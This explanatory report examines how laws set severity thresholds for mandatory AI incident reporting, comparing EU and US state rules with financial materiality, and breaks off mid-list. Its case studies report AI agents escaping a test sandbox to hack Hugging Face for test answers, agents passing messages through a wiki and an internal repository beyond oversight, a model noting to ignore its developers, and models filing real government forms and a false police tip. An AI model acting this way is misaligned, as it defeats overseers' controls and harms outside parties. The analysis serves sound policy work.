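# Setting severity thresholds for mandatory AI incident reporting

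## What a severity threshold decides

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. American airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, hospitals must report severe incidents, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine safety-critical industries, including these. Since 2023, China, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have imposed versions of the duty on companies that build or sell artificial intelligence.

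The case for mandatory reporting rests on companies having information that others lack. Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), and testing before release cannot anticipate everything that happens in use. Arnold and Llerena (2026) add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events unless a law makes them.

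No law can require companies to report every incident, though. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, added 148 entries in May, June and July 2026, and those are only the cases that became public. A single company can have far more. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If each of them counted as an incident, OpenAI would have to file about half a million reports a week. So the law needs a severity threshold, which sets how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

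Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses count as hazards. For example, when the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit access to new models because of cybersecurity concerns, the OECD's monitor of AI news classed the event as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred (*US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, 2026). Perset and Aranda also define a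 "serious" AI incident, but they leave each country to decide how severe the harm must be.

### The parts of a threshold

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that keeps the books of small firms. A faulty update goes out on a Friday, and over the weekend the agent deletes unpaid invoices at 40 client firms, which lose about $30,000 each. By law, any incident in which an AI system causes more than $1 million in property damage must be reported within 15 days. Whether the company has to report this one depends on seven choices by the law's drafters, several of them easy to overlook.

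A severity threshold decides, among other things, what kinds of event companies must report. A threshold of "property damage" may not cover lost invoices. Perset and Aranda put financial losses under harm to property, but a judge might limit the phrase to physical things. Drafters can also use an event trigger, which is a listed type of event that companies must report regardless of the consequences. Under international health rules, for example, a single case of smallpox is enough to require a report.

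The next choices are the measure of severity and the cut-off, the point on that measure where the duty begins. The weekend's damage can be measured as $1.2 million, 40 firms affected, or two days of disruption, but a law that counts only injured people would not cover it. Drafters can set the cut-off as a quantity, called a numerical threshold, or use a word such as "serious" or "material", called a qualitative threshold. A qualitative threshold leaves both the measure and the cut-off open until somebody judges the case.

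What counts as one incident matters most here. Forty incidents of $30,000 each fall far below the threshold, while one incident with the same total, $1.2 million, crosses it. Adding related incidents together before comparing them with the threshold is called aggregation. The invented law has no rule on aggregation, and neither do many real ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when one incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

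Suppose the agent asked for confirmation before each deletion and a tired clerk clicked yes. Whether the AI system caused the loss depends on which causal links the law covers. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sorts these links into two groups. In direct links, the system is the main cause, contributes to the harm, or fails to act when it should have. Indirect links include overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. A law that uses the word "causes" may cover only direct links, while the OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", also covers a loss that the clerk approved.

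The company also has to make the first judgment about whether the incident qualifies, because nobody else knows the facts, though the company may not know them all either. The losses are in its clients' accounts, and weeks may pass before anyone adds them up. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem with more serious events, such as model theft, where a developer can see that thieves have copied a model but not what they do with it afterwards. Arnold and Llerena therefore object to thresholds that depend on facts known only after an investigation, since the purpose of the report is to produce those facts.

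Last, the threshold affects when the reporting deadline starts. The ordinary deadline in both the EU and California is fifteen days, but those days could be counted from the update on Friday, the first complaint on Monday, or the day the company's accountants put the total above $1 million, which may take a month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines that require a finished analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a short notice soon after discovery and amend it as it learns more.

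### What the reports are for

Drafters' choices on these points should depend on what the authority plans to do with the reports. It may want to respond to an emergency, enforce the law, or help the whole industry learn.

A report meant for emergency response has to arrive while somebody can still act. Gomez and colleagues would require one before any harm is confirmed if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. That suggests a short list of events that trigger a report, a deadline in hours, and very few required facts. The bookkeeping company would not owe this report if it had already withdrawn the update, because there would be nothing left to stop.

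Enforcement requires evidence of definite harm and a firm causal link, because the authority must be able to show that the company crossed the line. It can also wait longer for that evidence. The prospect of having to report may itself change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory notice of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. They suggest deterrence as a possible reason.

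A threshold meant to help people learn from incidents needs to be much lower. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a threshold at major harm would have excluded nearly all the reports. For learning, an incident's novelty also matters more than the amount of harm. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what would most change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, and they expect some types of event to matter less once people understand them. Other developers would learn much more from the first firm whose invoices were deleted than from the fortieth.

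One system can rarely do all of this. Wei and Heim found few that combine learning with accountability, because people who fear a fine withhold information. American aviation separates the two. Staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and has received more than two million reports since 1975. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a combination of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting for AI. The Frontier Model Forum would likewise leave most near misses to voluntary exchange. Its members are among the companies that would otherwise have to report them, and voluntary schemes depend heavily on goodwill. When American rail regulators copied the aviation scheme, 23 of about 800 railroads joined.

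### Two errors and a decision rule

With any threshold, the authority will sometimes miss a serious event and sometimes receive a report of a trivial one. Raising the threshold reduces the number of trivial reports but causes more serious events to be missed. Missing a serious event can do more harm, since a warning might have saved many lives. A trivial report takes some hours of work, but the hours add up, and both Wei and Heim and the Frontier Model Forum warn that too many reports can hide the ones that matter. Gomez and colleagues worry more about missed events. They applied their own criteria to ten incidents and concluded that the EU and Californian rules share design faults that allow serious harms to go unreported. Ten chosen cases can show that such gaps exist, but not how often real incidents go unreported because of them.

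A simple rule puts both errors on one scale. Let *p* be the chance that a report leads to useful action, *H* the harm which that action averts, and *c* the cost of filing and reading the report. The report is worth requiring when

*p* × *H* > *c*

Suppose the company and the authority together spend $5,000 on a report, and there is a 1% chance (*p*) that it averts $2 million of harm. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000, four times the cost. The duty to report is therefore worth having even though 99 in 100 such reports avert no harm. At the same cost and harm, it breaks even at a 0.25% chance, or one useful report in 400. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of *p* for AI incidents, and some harms, such as a violation of someone's rights, have no agreed price.

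In the rule, *H* is future harm, whereas a severity threshold usually measures harm already done. Past harm is a good proxy for future harm only to the extent that big accidents indicate big dangers. The proxy fails for a near miss that exposes a grave fault. It also fails at the other extreme, because a law that covers only mass death or enormous damage, as Arnold and Llerena point out, gives the government little information it would not have anyway.

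The value of *p* depends on who reads the report as well as on the event. If an agency has no staff to study the reports or no power to act on them, *p* is close to zero however serious the incidents are. A threshold that suits a well-equipped regulator may therefore waste money when the regulator is weak.

Cut-offs also have to be judged at the margin, by the costs and benefits of the reports that a change adds or removes. Suppose a law produces 1,000 reports a year like the one above, and legislators lower the cut-off, which brings in another 1,000 that each have only a 0.1% chance of preventing harm. The extra reports cost $5 million and avert $2 million of harm on average, so the change is a mistake. An official who checked only the totals would miss this, because the enlarged scheme still produces $22 million of benefit for $10 million of cost.

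The rule also explains why reporting must be mandatory. The company bears much of *c*, but most of *H* goes to other people, so a company acting only in its own interest would report too little.

### Rules and standards

A company in the middle of an incident can hardly estimate *p* and *H* with any confidence. Lawmakers can estimate them in advance and set a specific threshold, or they can use a general term and let the company, and later a regulator or court, apply it to the facts. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the classic economic account of this choice. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while an adjudicator settles the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when applying it to what a driver did.

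In Kaplow's account, rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more each time somebody has to interpret or apply them, so rules are the better choice when cases are frequent and alike. Suppose that working out a good numerical threshold costs $1 million more than writing the word "serious", and that it saves $4,000 of legal advice and argument per incident. The threshold would recover its extra cost after 250 incidents, which would take 2,500 years for a kind of event that happens once a decade. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

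*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Critics conflate the two when they fault rules, as they often do, for catching trivial cases and missing serious ones. A single dollar figure is a crude rule, but a rule can also combine several measures and make exceptions, though it is then harder to write and to follow.

Kaplow's reasoning supports numerical thresholds for faked images and wrong advice, which recur often and in similar forms. It supports judgement for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, which are rare and unlike one another. California's law does nearly the opposite, setting exact figures (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) for some of the rarest events. This approach has some merit, because a company with fifteen days to report must decide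 what "serious" means before any court has ruled on it, when a vague word is hardest to apply.

Financial reporting is a useful comparison because companies have faced the same choice in their accounts for decades. A fact or error is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accountants long used a percentage as a shortcut for judging materiality, and were criticised for it. Perset and Aranda use the same word when they describe serious AI incidents as "substantial, material" ones, and in both fields the company with something to hide makes the first judgement. But investors read accounts to price shares, while regulators read incident reports to prevent harm. An error of $1 million may not matter to investors in a very large company, but a death is equally grave whatever the company's size. Accounts also express everything in money, whereas incidents include deaths,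 outages and violated rights. The financial record is therefore better evidence of how companies behave near a threshold than of where an AI law should set one.

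## What AI laws make reportable now, and how three incidents of 2026 fared

The European Union and three American states have put severity thresholds for AI incidents into law, and three incidents from 2026 can be checked against them. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had filled an abandoned German website with thousands of posts. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications with the US State Department. None of these incidents clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident, and commentators disagree about whether the July incident met the EU's.

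### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" once and attaches two reporting duties to it. Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
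- (c) a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened, so a near miss is never a serious incident. The causal test is as wide as the OECD's, so a loss could count even if a clerk approved it. The severity test is narrower and almost entirely qualitative. One death is enough, but for most other harms the company has to decide what "serious" means, and DLA Piper reports broad industry complaints that the Act leaves such terms vague or undefined. Some words, such as "irreversible", are demanding if taken literally, since a two-day power cut is serious but perhaps not irreversible.

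The Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance on one of the two duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The Act's wording on fundamental rights does not include "serious", so on its face any breach would be reportable. The draft would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One of the draft's examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. A single wrongful rejection by such a system would probably not have to be reported.

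That guidance concerns the first duty, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report first. For medical devices, and for some systems whose providers already report under equivalent EU rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so providers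 report a patient's death under the older rules.

The start date of this duty is less clear. Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed at least one related duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Article 27, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. A provider could reasonably ask whether it must report incidents with a high-risk system before the other rules on such systems apply.

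The second duty matters more for the incidents of 2026. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must do this "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show how they will comply, does. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI has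 signed the whole code.

The five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list. A breach does not always lead to one of the four harms. The Commission has said in separate guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that those guidelines are not binding.

However severe an incident is, Article 55's duties apply only once the model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, except for real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this exception applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Lawmakers and legal experts are now debating whether to amend the Act to cover models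 in testing.

A wrong guess can lead to a fine. The Next Web notes that the Commission has had the power to fine these providers since August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger, and supplying incomplete information is one of the grounds.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers. Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It can take four forms:

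1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

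A catastrophic risk is, in short, a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds apply directly to the second category, and to the fourth because its definition uses the word "catastrophic". Theft of a model or loss of control is reportable if it causes even one bodily injury.

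As a result, the reporting threshold varies sharply with the type of event. If a chatbot gives one user fatally wrong medical advice, no category applies, because nobody stole the model, nobody lost control of it and one death is far below the threshold of 50. In the EU, a single death meets the definition of a serious incident. If thieves copy the weights of the most capable model and nobody is hurt, none of the three state laws requires a report, although the theft might matter far more than many injuries.

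OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's law and the EU code, describes how the company decides whether an incident is reportable. Staff, automated monitoring, users or the press flag a possible incident. A response team then determines its severity, investigates, and compares the findings with the criteria in each law. The framework says systemic risks include those of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. California's threshold also counts serious injuries, so an incident with 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries would exceed it but not the fatality figure in OpenAI's description. That description is a guide to assessing risks, and OpenAI says it checks incidents against the laws themselves.

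California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but their laws don't take effect until the beginning of 2027, so only California's was in force in 2026. The shared definition was still in place at the end of November, when Fischer and Presta called it narrow and wrote that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met it.

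### The American federal process

No federal statute clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, but on 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new presidential task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

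The statement set no severity threshold either. Read literally, it would cover every incident involving any model, which would be far too many to report for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Some days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. A usable threshold would have to come from that work.

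The closest thing to one is in voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the day after that appointment. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the guidance's central term, the "control incident". A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but misbehavior caused by an outsider tricking the agent does not. The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and gives companies channels for sharing both kinds.

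"Significant" still needs interpreting, but it applies to what the agent did, while "serious" in the EU definition applies to what happened to other people. The agencies are still working on the subject. One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed new resources for incident readiness among model developers as future work in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026).

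| Regime | What it measures | Cut-off | Must harm have happened? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death and health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and environment | One death; otherwise mostly "serious" | Yes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU, Article 55 with the Code of Practice (most powerful general-purpose models) | The same harms; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | As above; a "serious" breach | Yes, unless a breach counts by itself | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for a breach and 15 for serious harm |
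| California, SB 53 (frontier developers) | Deaths, injuries, damage in money, deception of the developer | One bodily injury after model theft or loss of control; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, for a catastrophe; "materially increased catastrophic risk" for deception | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
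| US task force statement, October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | None set | No | "Immediately" |
| US agencies' guidance, October 2026 (voluntary) | Uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls | "Significant" | No | None binding |

The bookkeeping company with 40 angry clients would probably not have to report its incident under any of the binding laws. Bookkeeping is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and a firm that sells an agent built on another company's model is not a frontier developer. Scope rules like these exclude a large class of incidents before their severity is considered.

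### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a public platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents responsible were its own. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any human instruction. OpenAI said they reached a limited amount of private data (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

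California's law was in force, but state officials said the breach did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four categories are easy to rule out because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth covers deception, and Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions one at a time.

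Arnold and Llerena are uncertain whether the breach meets the condition of deceptive techniques. The agents got round restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but they may just have used every means available. Public accounts do not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the next condition, that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and, as far as anyone knows, did not plan for an attack on a real company.

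The condition that the event demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with little monetary loss and no injuries too remote from mass casualties. OpenAI's own framework gives some support to the opposite view. It lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which includes a model "evading the controls" of its developer. It also gives the autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities as an example of the highest tier of cyber risk, and the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out. One such exploit does not put a model in that tier, which requires the ability to find and exploit these flaws across many well-defended critical systems or to devise new attacks from a general goal. But the exploit is still evidence of the kind of risk the statute describes, and a state official with access to OpenAI's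 records might have found it sufficient.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the breach anyway, after 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence. The states could make that demand because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both publicly disclosed the breach.

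New York's and Illinois's laws would have led to the same result as California's if they had been in force, because they use the same definition. OpenAI would have had 72 hours instead of 15 days to work through these conditions.

In the EU, Article 73 does not apply, because a frontier model under test is not a high-risk system on the market. Whether Article 55 applies is less clear. The breach caused no death, no damage to critical infrastructure and no obvious serious harm to property. Access to private data might breach the right to data protection, but the Commission's draft reading of "serious", if it carried over to Article 55, would require large-scale interference. Fischer and Presta therefore conclude that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the event. The event could still be reportable under the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, where a serious cybersecurity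 breach is enough, and a break-in at another company fits that description well.

That route again depends on whether the model was on the EU market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released, which could put the incident outside Article 55. But the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was on the EU market in July, Article 55 could still apply.

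In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case make this plausible. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone, or if the agents had done something strange on the internet that did not amount to a break-in, even though the model would have shown about the same danger.

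OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but it may not have accepted that it had a duty to, since a company facing large fines has reason to report a doubtful case. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. EU law does not require an independent outside investigation of an incident, a gap that GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises.

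The American federal guidance did not exist in July, but under its definition the breach would clearly be a control incident, because the agents took uninstructed actions that defeated the limits on the test. An analyst could classify it this way without knowing whether the agents meant to deceive anyone or how much damage the breach did at Hugging Face.

### The posts on a German wiki

DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents occupied it for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, making an estimated 17,000 to 18,000 posts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the events from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI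 confirmed them the next day, though Reuters reported that its leadership had known for weeks.

OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. It had handled the Hugging Face breach under its standard procedures for security incidents, but had treated the wiki more like a research finding. This choice of category strongly affects what gets reported, because every company has established routines for reporting security incidents, and few have any for odd behaviour by a model.

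Under the state laws, the wiki posts do not fall into any of the three categories that require harm. They could fall into the fourth only if someone showed that the agents used the site deceptively to get around OpenAI's monitoring. A private message board on a forgotten website looks suspicious, but the agents may have used it because it was a convenient place to leave notes, and the posts alone do not show which purpose they had. The episode seems to have occurred outside any test designed to produce it. The link to a catastrophe with 50 casualties is weaker than in the Hugging Face case, since the agents attacked nobody. Adding the posts together would not change the result, because none of the four categories depends on the number of posts.

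The EU's rules fit the case no better. There was no theft and no measurable harm, and The Next Web concludes that the episode matches none of the Code's categories cleanly. Filling a stranger's website with machine-written text could count as property damage, but hardly as serious damage. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report but would not say when, so it is unclear whether the report arrived "without undue delay". Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, or said whether the agents ran on models that were on the market.

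In another case that September, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the matter and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies. OpenAI did report a different event that had no demonstrated harm. Because the threshold is qualitative and its interpretation is unsettled, an outsider can hardly tell whether OpenAI broke the law by not filing a formal report on RubyGems or interpreted it fairly.

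Whether the wiki case counts as a control incident under the American guidance depends on facts that OpenAI holds. Nobody appears to have instructed the agents to post, and two months of posting is significant by most standards. It is unclear whether the posts compromised a limit that OpenAI had set, such as a rule that agents work separately or leave outside websites alone. If OpenAI never set such a limit, the definition might not apply, which would favor operators with the fewest controls.

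### The visa applications

Anthropic's case had the smallest effects. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer describes. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report on this and other unintended actions the next day.

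No state law requires this incident to be reported. Nobody was hurt, so it could qualify only under the deception category, and the model appears to have been trying to finish its task without concealing anything from Anthropic. The incident probably meets the condition about evaluations, because a test of form-filling is not designed to make a model file real applications. But twenty incomplete forms provide almost no evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

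The incident does not meet the EU definition either. The forms led to none of the four harms, and no system was compromised, so the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches did not apply. If the model was still unreleased, Article 55 would not have applied even if the outcome had been worse.

Only the federal guidance fits the episode. Hoefer notes that the episode looks much like the control incident the guidance describes, since the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process. The task force demanded immediate disclosure in response to Anthropic's report.

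Any deadline would have helped little here unless the company noticed the event quickly. In another episode from Anthropic's disclosure, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip, when a 15-day or 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not yet have started. The wiki case has the same problem, since outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, made it public.

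### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI responded to the criticism over the wiki by saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events, and promised its own framework within weeks. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework is voluntary and provides for public disclosure, whereas reports under the EU code go to the authorities.

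Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish the case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their proposal to disclose is overruled.

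An incident can fall under the framework without causing harm. Several of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework took place inside OpenAI's own systems. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board between training exercises that were supposed to be separate. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developers. Neither incident would come near a threshold of 50 casualties, but both are evidence about whether developers can control their models, which is the subject of the states' fourth category.

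Fried and Sabin report that the framework favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, and Kai Chen, one of its research leads, said the company hoped to inform future regulation. For now, then, its own staff decide case by case what to publish.

The deadlines are firmest for the incidents that affect outsiders least. An incident confined to OpenAI's servers can be public within six business days, while one like the Hugging Face breach would go on the track for complex cases involving third parties, which has no fixed deadline. OpenAI says that it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but that security and legal obligations can delay the details.

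## How financial reporting came to distrust the five per cent rule

Accountants have long faced a decision like the one OpenAI's staff now make about incidents. An auditor who finishes checking a company's accounts usually has a list of misstatements, and somebody has to decide which ones the company must correct. American accounting standards do not apply to immaterial items, so an immaterial error can stay. For decades, many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as executives taking the company's money. At a company that earned $20 million, an error of $900,000 could stay in the accounts, but one of $1.1 million had to be corrected.

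The rule was appealing because it adjusted to the size of the company and anyone could apply it in a minute. It also helped auditors, who are paid by the companies they check, because pointing to a number is easier than telling a client that an error looks bad. Accountants had always enjoyed being able to ignore things that were small enough, according to IR Impact's *Material things* (1999). Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* notes that even staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, had widely used the 5% measure.

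The 5% rule was less exact than it sounded. In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, looked at two studies of how auditors judged materiality. One found no uniformity among them, and the other found widespread use of a rule of thumb of 5 to 10% of net income. FASB refused to set official percentages because it believed only people with all the facts can make the judgement. This history comes from the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which turned the regulator against the 5% rule.

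People also had to choose what the 5% was a percentage of. A $1.5 million error is 7.5% of a $20 million profit but only 0.75% of $200 million in revenue. A company that wanted to avoid a correction could pick the bigger base.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

Meanwhile, the courts had developed a test that did not use percentages. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and then offered to acquire the rest, paying TSC's shareholders in its own securities. The two companies sent the shareholders a document recommending the deal. Northway, one of those shareholders, sued because the document left out several facts.

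An appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it does not have to be important enough to change the shareholder's vote.

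Because of the phrase "total mix", the same fact can be material in one document and immaterial in another. The companies had not told shareholders that National's president was chairman of TSC's board, but they had disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC's shares and had nominated five of its ten directors. A shareholder who read this already knew that National had influence over TSC, so the Court would not declare the omission material without a trial.

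In this case too, the percentage depended on which prices and values were used. National was paying partly in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrants traded at $5.25 each, but the document did not mention that TSC's investment bank had valued them at about $3.50. At market prices in early November, just before the document went out, the offer was 22% above the price of an ordinary TSC share. With the bank's value for the warrants, the premium was 2%. But TSC's shares had risen since the companies set the terms in early October, and against October prices the premium was 14% even with the bank's value. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether the difference had misled anyone.

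TSC concerned existing facts, but in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court had to deal with a merger that might never have happened. Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, had been discussing a merger with a larger company, Combustion Engineering, since 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and investors who had sold in the meantime sued.

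Basic wanted a bright line, meaning a test that turns on a single clear fact. Merger talks, it argued, are immaterial until the two sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal. Three arguments supported this test, and the Court rejected all of them:

- News of talks that may collapse could mislead investors. The Court replied that investors are able to understand that mergers are risky.
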